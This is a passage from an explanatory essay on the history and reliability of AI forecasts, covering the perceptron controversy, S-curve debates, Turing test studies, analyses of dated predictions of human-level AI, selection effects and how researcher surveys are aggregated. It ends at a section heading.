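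It is harder to show that the promises depended on the money. Somebody would have to compare British forecasts from before and after the cuts, or British and American forecasts from the same years. If British researchers kept promising as much after the cuts, with little chance of being paid for it, that would be strong evidence against the money explanation. Papert's 1968 memo is weak evidence against it. He told readers at his own laboratory, which had no grants to give him, that the field's leaders were underestimating what they had achieved.

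### Promises that help to fulfil themselves

The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises affect research, whether or not they come true. A promise can attract money to one line of work and draw in students and companies that don't want to miss out. Once a sponsor has accepted it, researchers have to treat it as a target, and their combined effort makes the promised result more likely. Moore's law is an example. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year (he later said every two years), and chip companies then planned their research to keep pace.

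Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, apply this reasoning to AGI. They trace it to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who predicted a "singularity", a point when machine intelligence would change human life beyond recognition. In 1993, Vinge added that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

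Lighthill, on the other side of the debate, predicted that general-purpose AI would lose prestige, then funding, and that the field would break up into specialities. His report then helped to destroy that prestige in Britain. The decade that followed is therefore poor evidence that he had foreseen anything, just as a chip company's success in meeting its own schedule is poor evidence for a law of nature.

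Belief in a technology can bring in money for computers and staff, but it can't make a hard problem easy. American agencies believed in machine translation for years, but as Lighthill noted, a 1966 review by the US National Academy of Sciences found very little useful result for the enormous sums spent. Expectations therefore can't fully explain which research succeeds, since some well-funded work fails and some neglected ideas later succeed. Neural networks, the basis of nearly all current AI, were neglected for a long time.

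### What Minsky and Papert proved

The perceptron was an early neural network that learned to sort things into two classes. It multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results, and output yes if the total was above a threshold. When the output was wrong in training, a simple rule adjusted the weights. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, proposed building one in 1957. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, quotes the project's ambitions, which included machines that would eventually form concepts, translate languages and collate military intelligence.

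Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert examined what perceptrons could compute in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A small example illustrates the kind of result they found. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output yes when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> and the threshold t.

- When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so t is at least 0.
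- When only one input is 1, the answer should be yes, so w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> are each greater than t.
- When both are 1, the answer should be no, so w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> is at most t.

But if each weight is greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. No weights can meet all the conditions, so no amount of training will help.

A second layer removes the difficulty. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and a final unit turns on when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert's proofs concerned perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. They judged that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile", but they had no proof that such networks were useless. Nobody then had a good general method for training them. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History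 of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls this problem a "reverse salient", a part of a technology that lags behind and holds up the rest.

### How a theorem became a verdict

Many people nevertheless came to believe that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be a dead end. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examined how this "official history" arose. Minsky and Papert belonged to the rival school of symbolic AI, whose researchers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Olazaran argues that the official reading emerged because that school became established as an institution, with its own ways of distributing money and authority. Researchers who worked on the problem had been able to interpret the evidence in several ways. By the 1970s, according to Chauvet, symbolic researchers had almost undisputed control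 of the field's funds, graduate programmes, journals and conferences.

After neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history. The theorems were the same as in 1969, but people now saw them as facts about one simple machine. The rivalry explanation predicts this. The new winners also had a flattering story. Papert (1988) remarked that the standard history cast him in a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, and that its romance probably added to the excitement about neural networks.

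Triple Ampersand (2020) describes a still common belief that *Perceptrons* led to an "AI winter", fifteen years without AI research. There can't have been such a gap, because the field was busy when Lighthill reviewed it in 1972. Chauvet instead says that Lighthill's report started the AI winter.

The fall and rise of neural networks also has technical explanations, which count against rivalry as the whole cause. In the 1980s researchers took up back-propagation, which trains several layers by working backwards from the error in the final answer, and computers had become much cheaper by then. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *the perceptron controversy* argues that early neural networks would have needed unaffordable amounts of silicon, whatever Minsky and Papert had written. Chauvet points out that symbolic programs of the period solved logic puzzles fairly easily, while networks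 needed enormous calculations for simple pattern recognition. A funder with no loyalty to either school might well have backed the symbolic one. The rivalry explanation would be much stronger if there were evidence that funders turned down networks that did a task better than symbolic programs at the same cost.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, makes a more radical claim, drawn from sociologists of science such as Harry Collins and Bruno Latour. He says that a controversy ends when one side assembles more allies and resources, and that the winning side's technical superiority is a result of that ending and so cannot have caused it. This goes too far, because the proof about two inputs would have held whichever school controlled the journals. People could disagree about what the proof implied for larger networks, but the success of later networks settled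 that question.

If Olazaran is even partly right, though, this is a poor example of a habit peculiar to AI. He thinks all sciences use rhetoric to end their disputes, and he doesn't regard it as a failing. Collins developed the scheme by studying physicists who disagreed about gravitational waves.

### One curve and two futures

Some people with no AI funding to protect or AI rivals to defeat have predicted runaway technical progress. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production to a "Law of Acceleration", which he later applied to thought. According to Fisher and Severini, he expected the pace of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

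Fisher and Severini, who work on government at Georgetown University, think views like his still divide the AI debate. They call the two camps transformationalists, who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. They say the camps disagree more about history than about the technology. The clearest example is a long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used extensively in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

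Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing quickly and then levelling off. But he argues that a new technology with a steeper curve takes over each time, so progress as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, traces it back to the Big Bang, and expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Modis thinks that everything subject to competition eventually meets a limit, and that the exponential growth Kurzweil considers endless may be the middle of one very large S-curve. Kurzweil has replied that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

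The mathematics explains why data didn't settle the argument. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate at any moment is r(1 − N/K), where N is the present size, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when the ceiling is far away. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling at all. The following figures are for something that starts at 1 and would grow tenfold each decade if nothing stopped it:

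| Decades | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 99 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

After one decade, a forecaster whose measurements are accurate to about 10% cannot tell these futures apart. After two decades, the forecaster can detect the low ceiling but not the high one. Before a ceiling is detectable, the forecaster needs some other reason to expect one at a particular height, such as a physical limit or the size of a population.

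Modis had a good reason of that kind when he forecast internet use in 2005, because no more than 100% of people can use the internet. He fitted an S-curve to data from the early 2000s and expected use to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini report that in the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had said that his figure was only notional and that later data could change the curve. His error doesn't support Kurzweil, since internet use can't grow exponentially forever. But Modis set the ceiling too low even though he had the right kind of curve and knew the highest the ceiling could be.

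Both men's general theories can fit almost any result. If computer chips stop improving, Kurzweil can say that one S-curve has ended and wait for the next. If progress continues, Modis can raise the ceiling. They risk being proved wrong only when they give dates or levels, as Modis did here and Kurzweil has done in many predictions that others have since graded.

### Have the unanswerable questions started to get answers?

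In January 2025 Fisher and Severini named three questions central to the dispute: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether we could recognise it, what time frames suit technological predictions, and whether progress will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. They wrote that none of the possible answers is "liable to scientific proof". Less than two years later, that claim looks too strong for parts of the first and third questions.

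The question of whether machines are intelligent is partly about what they can do and partly about what they are. Research has begun to answer the first part. Since the start of 2025, one machine has passed Turing's original test, another has reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have learned unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that systems which learn from people will not do better than people. The apparently new solutions to Erdős's problems count against that argument, although a few successes don't refute it. We cannot learn from such experiments whether a machine has any experience of what it is doing. They also give no reason for a philosopher who thinks intelligence is biological by definition to change their mind.

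Evidence since 2025 has helped least with the question about time frames, because twenty-odd months can test a forecast for 2026 but not one for 2045. More evidence could still help answer it. If forecasters record their predictions for one, ten and thirty years ahead, somebody can eventually work out how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. Acemoglu may have been wise to limit his economic forecast to ten years, and a long enough record would show whether he was.

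Fisher and Severini imagine progress as a race between innovations and the bottlenecks that hold them up, but they give no unit for either, so nobody can measure which is ahead. They cite an economic study that measured something similar and found that research productivity was halving about every thirteen years. They present this as bad news for transformationalists. But if the amount of research effort doubles every thirteen years, progress stays steady even though each researcher achieves less. The pace of progress then depends on whether AI systems can add research effort faster than the problems get harder, and people can test that. The early results are mixed. AI systems have apparently solved a few of Erdős's problems, but they failed to satisfy the scientists in the Carnegie Mellon test.

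Test scores are less useful here than they seem, because a percentage has to level off as it nears 100. The best score on the successor to SWE-bench Verified more than tripled in eight months, although slow gains on the original had looked like the top of an S-curve. This resembles Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves on a small scale, except that people created the new curve by writing a harder test. A measure with no upper limit would be better evidence.

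Fisher and Severini also overstate what a transformationalist has to prove. They say that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must argue that technology will continue to progress exponentially. But steady progress will reach any fixed goal, and soon if the goal is close. Sceptics need premises too, since a person who expects no AGI for fifty years must believe either that it is far beyond current technology or that progress will slow.

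Recent changes of mind also count against the idea that forecasts come mainly from views of history. Demis Hassabis and Daniel Kokotajlo each brought their expected dates much closer in under a year, and neither is likely to have changed his view of history that quickly. They may have been responding to evidence, or to the mood around them. A view of history could still explain why each of them expects such a machine at all.

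### A thirty-year cycle?

Chauvet finds that the debate repeats about every thirty years, when dramatic successes in AI provoke a wave of philosophical criticism. He puts the peaks around 1958, 1988 and 2018, and says some form of AI winter generally follows. The thirty-year estimate rests on only two intervals, and he was writing in the year of the third peak, so he could not know what would follow it.

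Chauvet's dates are also imprecise. He dates Dreyfus's criticism to 1958, but Dreyfus published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965. With the right date, the two intervals are 23 and 30 years. Chauvet also lists Deep Blue among the successes of the latest wave, although it beat Kasparov in 1997, closer to the second peak than to the third. He doesn't explain why a cycle would take thirty years, and he says himself that computing power grew without one.

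He is more convincing about the content of the criticism. In each round, critics asked whether a program's success on a task showed anything about human thinking, and whether it would carry over to everyday common sense. In 2018, for example, they doubted that deep learning could work out what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Current language models do this easily. Other complaints from that round have lasted better, including that people often can't trust a network's answers or see how it reached them.

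The years since 2018 don't fit the cycle so far. No AI winter had followed by late 2026, and both the successes and the spending had grown far beyond what Chauvet described. He could answer that it is too early to say, because Lighthill's report came fifteen years after the supposed peak of 1958, and the same delay after 2018 would put the next winter in 2033.

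## How have dated predictions of human-level AI fared?

Many predictions of human-level AI have already passed their dates. Critics usually quote the same few, along with Simon and Newell's four predictions from 1957. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder. He concluded that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known predictions. The earliest comes from Turing (1950), the paper that proposed the Turing test.

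| Source of the prediction | Wording | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes, an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification" | About 2000 | Came true about 25 years late |
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if selected scientists work together for a summer | 1956 | No agreed test |
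| Herbert Simon, 1960, reprinted 1965 | Machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | False |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | 1990s | False |
| *Life* magazine, quoting Minsky, 1970 | In three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973–78 | False, but Minsky denied saying it |
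| Ray Kurzweil, since 1999 | "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" | 2029 | Depends on the test |

Only the Simon and Minsky quotations are about human-level AI. The Dartmouth proposal promised a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language, but didn't say how large an advance would count as significant. John McCarthy, who co-wrote it, said fifty years later that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

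### Turing's five minutes

Turing predicted that by around the year 2000, people who questioned a machine for five minutes would identify it correctly no more than 70% of the time, so it would fool them at least 30% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures belong to his prediction and were never the pass mark for the test. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives the 30% version on one page, but on the next it lists the prediction as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000", which sounds much bolder.

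In Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, GPT-4 passed for human about half the time. Each judge talked to only one partner, a person or a machine. Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, came closer to Turing's original version by having judges talk to a person and a machine at once for five minutes. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. With the same instructions, they picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time.

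Judges also picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, slightly more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o. Turing was off by about 25 years, but he had set a fairly low bar, and a program written soon after his death came within seven percentage points of it.

Results also vary with the set-up. *Who are you?* reports that in one study GPT-4 scored 49.7% with the best instructions found, while real people scored 66%. In Finland, researchers predicted that judges would do better than chance because the model would struggle with Finnish language and culture, but *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that the judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. People do better when they can hear the conversation. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), they classified a mixture of spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time, just above Turing's limit. Familiarity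 with chatbots doesn't seem to help much. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes a Jones and Bergen study in which 284 people each played eight five-minute rounds, and those who said they knew more about language models were not consistently better.

These experiments complicate Kurzweil's prediction, which Armstrong and Sotala had cited as already checkable without rewording. On a five-minute test it came true four years early. But "a computer will pass the Turing test" leaves the length of the conversation and the choice of judges unspecified, so someone who wants two hours with an expert can say the question is still open. According to ZME Science, Kurzweil also predicted in 1999 that AGI would arrive by 2029, a date that hasn't come yet.

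Kurzweil's books also contain many predictions for years before 2029, and Armstrong and Sotala recommended grading forecasters like him on those. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) used his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They concluded from the five cases that experts are generally overconfident, that models do better than expert judgement, and that expert judgement about timelines is poor. Outside graders have no stake in Kurzweil's reputation, which is an advantage over Brooks's grading of his own predictions. But a forecaster can be good at predicting gadgets ten years ahead and bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, so even a fair grade for the earlier predictions is limited evidence about the 2029 one.

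### Simon and Minsky in context

People usually date Simon's twenty-year prediction to 1965. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, for example, gives its deadline as 1985. But Muehlhauser found the prediction in a text from 1960, so the deadline was 1980.

He also doubts that Simon was really predicting human-level AI, because the same paragraph says that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But comparative advantage doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or dig two trenches in an hour, and a person can write one report or dig one trench. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to dig a trench it could write five reports, while the person could write only one. It therefore makes sense to leave the digging to the person. Simon wrote that machines would "technologically" be capable of any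 work, and used the economics to explain why people would still have jobs. In context, he was predicting human-level AI, and the prediction was wrong.

Simon's other predictions in the same paragraph have been more accurate. He thought people would keep jobs longest in rough physical surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and in services that depend on meeting face to face. Robots are still poor at much of this work.

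The *Life* quotation is more doubtful. Brad Darrach wrote in the magazine that Minsky expected a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, and that colleagues who thought this wishful said fifteen. Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and later said Darrach had made it up. Darrach was certainly careless. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey, a robot at Stanford Research Institute, could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said the team had not given Darrach a demonstration because they were changing computer systems.

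Minsky's account of what he did believe is harder to confirm. He recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing this is from 1981. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime, and he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation. Critics can cite these statements, rather than the *Life* article, as evidence that he was too optimistic.

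Fewer people quote I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, but his record is more informative because he kept giving dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, that is, between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 for a machine that would set off an explosion in science. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. His predicted date had moved sixteen years later in eight years. Good at least stated his uncertainty and changed his mind in public, but his ranges were too narrow.

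### How 95 predictions became 95 dates

A handful of quotations can't show whether forecasters in general predicted human-level AI too early, since people remember the most embarrassing predictions. Armstrong and Sotala tried to be more systematic, using 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, had collected from the literature since 1950. They analyzed the 95 that gave a time for human-level AI. Most of the 257 were other kinds of claims, such as that AI is impossible or that it would cause mass unemployment.

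Armstrong then reduced each prediction to a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down, so "2030 to 2045" became 2037.
- If the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source reported many experts' opinions, he took the median expert.
- If the forecaster only dated something slightly below or well above human level, he used that date without adjusting it.

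Assigning a date to some predictions required judgement. If someone said in 2000 that AI would come "within thirty years", the predicted date could be 2030, or 2015 if the phrase is read as a range and the midpoint is used. In *AI timeline predictions*, a post about the same data, Armstrong admitted that some biases had certainly crept in, but thought the data was probably still the best available.

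The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven were beyond 2100. But 34 of the 95 (36%) were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. A popular explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make the work seem important but too far away for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and their waiting times were much like those in the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a hint that newer forecasters were repeating the old mistakes.

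Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor before they looked at the data. Psychologists have found that experts predict well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, and neither condition holds for people who forecast human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between grind, which is progress that comes from work and money, and insight, which requires a new idea. The timing of grind is fairly easy to predict. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such a problem will be settled. Many AI forecasters estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power. This method assumes that only grind is left, and the forecasters often gave no argument for that assumption.

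Armstrong and Sotala themselves called the cluster weak evidence, and almost two-thirds of the predictions fall outside it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) found little reason to think that bias had caused the cluster. If several people in different decades had evidence that suggested human-level AI was about twenty years away, their predictions would form the same pattern and be wrong without any of them trying to protect a career.

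### The column that didn't mean "expert"

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. They compared 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts" and found that 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. If this result holds, it suggests that knowing about AI doesn't help people predict when it will arrive.

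Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster had reached a prediction, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument. One of these was "expert authority", a label given to 62 predictions.

The "expert" label seems to have covered predictions by experts who relied on their own intuition and by non-experts who relied on experts. All other predictions were labelled "non-expert", including those by leading AI researchers who had given an argument. So the comparison was roughly between predictions with and without stated reasons. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appear in both groups because each explained only some of his predictions. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was counted as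 a "non-expert", and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an "expert".

Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He had coded the data one way, and through a misunderstanding the paper treated it as something else. He pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published the spreadsheet. That is to their credit, though the wrong result had circulated for more than three years by then.

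Armstrong redid the analysis with four real groups, separating researchers who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Apparently all groups (no label in the original) | 36% | 22% |

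Predictions differ a lot between groups. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose the 10-to-25-year window, and they resembled futurists more than they did their colleagues. People outside all three groups were the most sceptical. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", so a few more predictions could easily change the exact percentages. AI Impacts also found that AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did, by from about five years to at least sixty.

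This study therefore provides no support for the claim that experts and non-experts make similar predictions. The finding that the dates vary enormously still holds, because it did not depend on the mislabelled column. A weaker version of the cluster also remains, since Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". However, the new window is 50% wider than the old one and should include more predictions anyway.

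Grace's correction doesn't show that experts are accurate either, since two groups can disagree and both be wrong. If AGI researchers are right, people outside the field are much too pessimistic, but the groups could also differ because optimists choose to work on AGI.

### Do forecasters expect AI just before they die?

The Maes-Garreau law is the theory that people predict wonderful technologies for the latest year in which they could still benefit from them. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau. Maes had looked up people who publicly predicted that we would copy our minds into computers, and compared their dates with the years in which they would turn seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Brooks remembered that the years matched for every one of them, but nobody kept her data.

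Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, put human-level AI within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly across the thirty years on each side of expected death, about nine would fall in that ten-year window by chance.

AI Impacts tested the idea in another way. If the law held, a forecaster aged 40 who expects to live to 80 would predict AI in about 40 years, and one aged 70 would predict it in about 10, so age and predicted waiting time should have a strong negative correlation. In an edited version of the same data, the correlation was –0.017, which is practically zero.

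The law seems to be false for human-level AI, which is some evidence against the broader suspicion that wishful thinking drives the dates. Maes may still have been right about the people she studied, because copying a mind into a computer might save its owner from death fairly directly, while human-level AI wouldn't by itself. Wishful thinking could also take other forms. If forecasters of all ages predicted AI in ten years because they wanted it soon, their waiting times wouldn't depend on their age, and neither test would be likely to detect the bias.

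### Were the famous optimists typical?

In February 1973, while Lighthill's review threatened his laboratory at Edinburgh, Donald Michie published *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. It included a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. One question was how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50.

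These dates are much later than Simon's or Minsky's, or those that scientists were sending Lighthill at about the same time, and they come from more people. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers to this question, with a median of fifty years, and only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the Singularity Institute's collection. Under Armstrong's rule for groups of experts, the study of 95 predictions counted the whole poll as a single date, with no more weight than one futurist's remark.

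When Grace wrote in 2015, only the most optimistic quarter of respondents had turned out to be wrong. The fifty-year mark passed in 2022, so the middle group was wrong too. But the largest group, who said more than fifty years, were right. Critics of AI forecasting rarely mention them, which is odd because they are among the few early forecasters of human-level AI whose answers have already come true.

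The poll has weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said little about the method, and it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself. Respondents apparently had only about five options, so someone who thought 35 years may have had to choose 50, and nobody asked how confident they were. Michie himself wrote that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress. By 1972 researchers had also had time to see early hopes fail, so the answers don't show what the same people would have said in 1957.

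There is some evidence of earlier doubters. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said he would bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Two years later, Claude Shannon, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, wrote that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. Muehlhauser observes that most early papers include nothing about when human-level AI would arrive, and suspects that doubters had less reason to write about it. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from human-level thought.

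The years after the poll also don't fit the stereotype that researchers always say AI is twenty years away. The collection contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz, all based on extrapolating computing power. If the stereotype were true, there should have been many in the 1980s, when companies were spending heavily on expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of that decade was mostly about useful products.

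The collection is narrow in other ways. In an edited version, Muehlhauser assigned 5 predictions to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and 23 to people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He lists another 29 as "other", which adds up to 75, but he gives a total of 65. The 29 is probably meant to be 19, because he also says that the first three groups make up about 70%. Either way, much of what people call the record of AI forecasting comes from a few social circles.

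### Which predictions reach the record

AI Impacts identifies two selection effects that would make published dates too early even if everyone were honest. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to make a career of it and become the experts others quote. Among people who have a view, those who expect an early date are more likely to publish it or have it published. AI Impacts made a rough guess that the first effect could make median dates about two decades earlier, and the second less than one decade earlier.

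An invented example shows how the effects combine. In 2000, ten equally well-informed people privately expect human-level AI in 2010, 2015, 2020, 2025, 2035, 2045, 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150. The three with the latest dates think it is too distant to be worth working on and become chemists instead. The other seven go into AI, but the three of them who expect it after 2030 never announce a date, because newspapers aren't interested in predictions that distant.

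| Whose dates count | Median date | Already wrong in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten people | 2040 | 4 of 10 |
| The seven in the field | 2025 | 4 of 7 |
| The four who publish | 2017 | 4 of 4 |

Nobody exaggerated, and six of the original ten predictions could still be right. But a historian who reads only the published ones will find that they all failed, and may conclude that these people can't forecast. If human-level AI came in 2045, one person would have predicted the exact year, and the median of all ten predictions would have been five years early, compared with about 28 years for the median of the published ones.

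Real selection is messier than this. Publishers also like bold denials, as Dreyfus's career suggests, and a sceptic may enter the field to prove the optimists wrong. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers fits well with optimists being more likely to enter the field, but AGI researchers might instead have learned something the others hadn't, or have become more hopeful after years of working on the problem. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people for their dates before they chose a career and again later. A survey avoids much of the bias in who publishes predictions because it also collects answers from people who would never have volunteered a date. If it only asks people in the field, it can't do much about the bias in who enters it.

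### Why every expired prediction is wrong

The historian in the example would have another problem even if all ten people had published. If the train has not arrived by ten o'clock, every guess of an earlier time has failed, and the later guesses can't be judged yet. This is true whether the train comes at five past ten or never.

Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction that it would arrive by a date now past is wrong, and no prediction of a later date can yet have proved right. This would be true however good the forecasters were, so we can't judge them by the failure of the expired predictions. Some people would dispute that all these predictions failed. Greg Brockman, for example, thinks AGI is already here, which would mean that a few predictions for the mid-2020s have come true.

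Missed dates are still evidence about the people who gave them. Suppose that in 2000 one forecaster thought human-level AI equally likely to arrive in each of the century's ten decades, at 10% per decade, and another was 90% sure it would arrive by 2020. The first gave an 80% chance to what happened, which was that it didn't arrive by then, and the second gave only 10%, so we should now trust the first more. She has no reason to give up on the remaining eight decades, and ruling out the first two raises her probability for each of them from 10% to 12.5%. Most of the famous forecasters gave a date with no probability, which makes it hard to say how badly they did.

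A prediction that human-level AI will not arrive before some date comes true if the date passes without it, as the answers of Michie's most cautious respondents did in 2022, and can be proved wrong only if human-level AI arrives sooner. So until human-level AI appears, sceptics' records will look better than optimists', however well either side reasons.

That advantage would disappear if human-level AI arrived. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner*, Brooks said it would be "well over 100 years" before machines were recognisably as intelligent and conscious as people. If a machine as intelligent as people appeared in 2027, Simon's prediction would be off by 47 years and Brooks's by most of a century, though Brooks could still argue that the machine wasn't conscious.

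## What do surveys of AI researchers tell us?

Surveys avoid much of the bias that arises because only some people publish predictions. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the researchers answered in December 2024. They gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

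That doesn't mean the typical respondent wrote down 2042. Nobody need have written it down, because the year comes from a calculation.

### How many answers become one year

1. Each respondent gives three points. In the "fixed probabilities" version of the question, they say how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the "fixed years" version, they give the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years.
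2. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, to get a probability for every year. The usual choice is a gamma curve, whose form depends on two numbers called shape and scale.
3. The analyst combines all the curves into one.
4. The headline is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers reach 50% after 10, 30 and 100 years, and each thinks the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year until it comes. Averaging their probabilities at each date gives the last row:

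| | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| Second researcher | 21% | 50% | 90% |
| Third researcher | 7% | 19% | 50% |
| Average | 26% | 52% | 80% |

The average passes 50% after about 28 years, a figure that none of them gave and that hides a tenfold disagreement.

Grace and colleagues averaged this way in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), who ran a similar survey in 2019, instead took the median shape and the median scale. In the example, this gives the second researcher's curve, so the headline forecast becomes 30 years and the chance within a century rises from 80% to 90%. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to the 2016 answers, the 50% year moved from 2061 to 2058.

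Three years hardly matters in a forecast this long. The far end of the curve is less trustworthy because a gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so it can't represent a respondent who thinks there is a one in five chance that machines will never get there. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement, so two analysts can publish different curves from the same answers.

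### Six surveys

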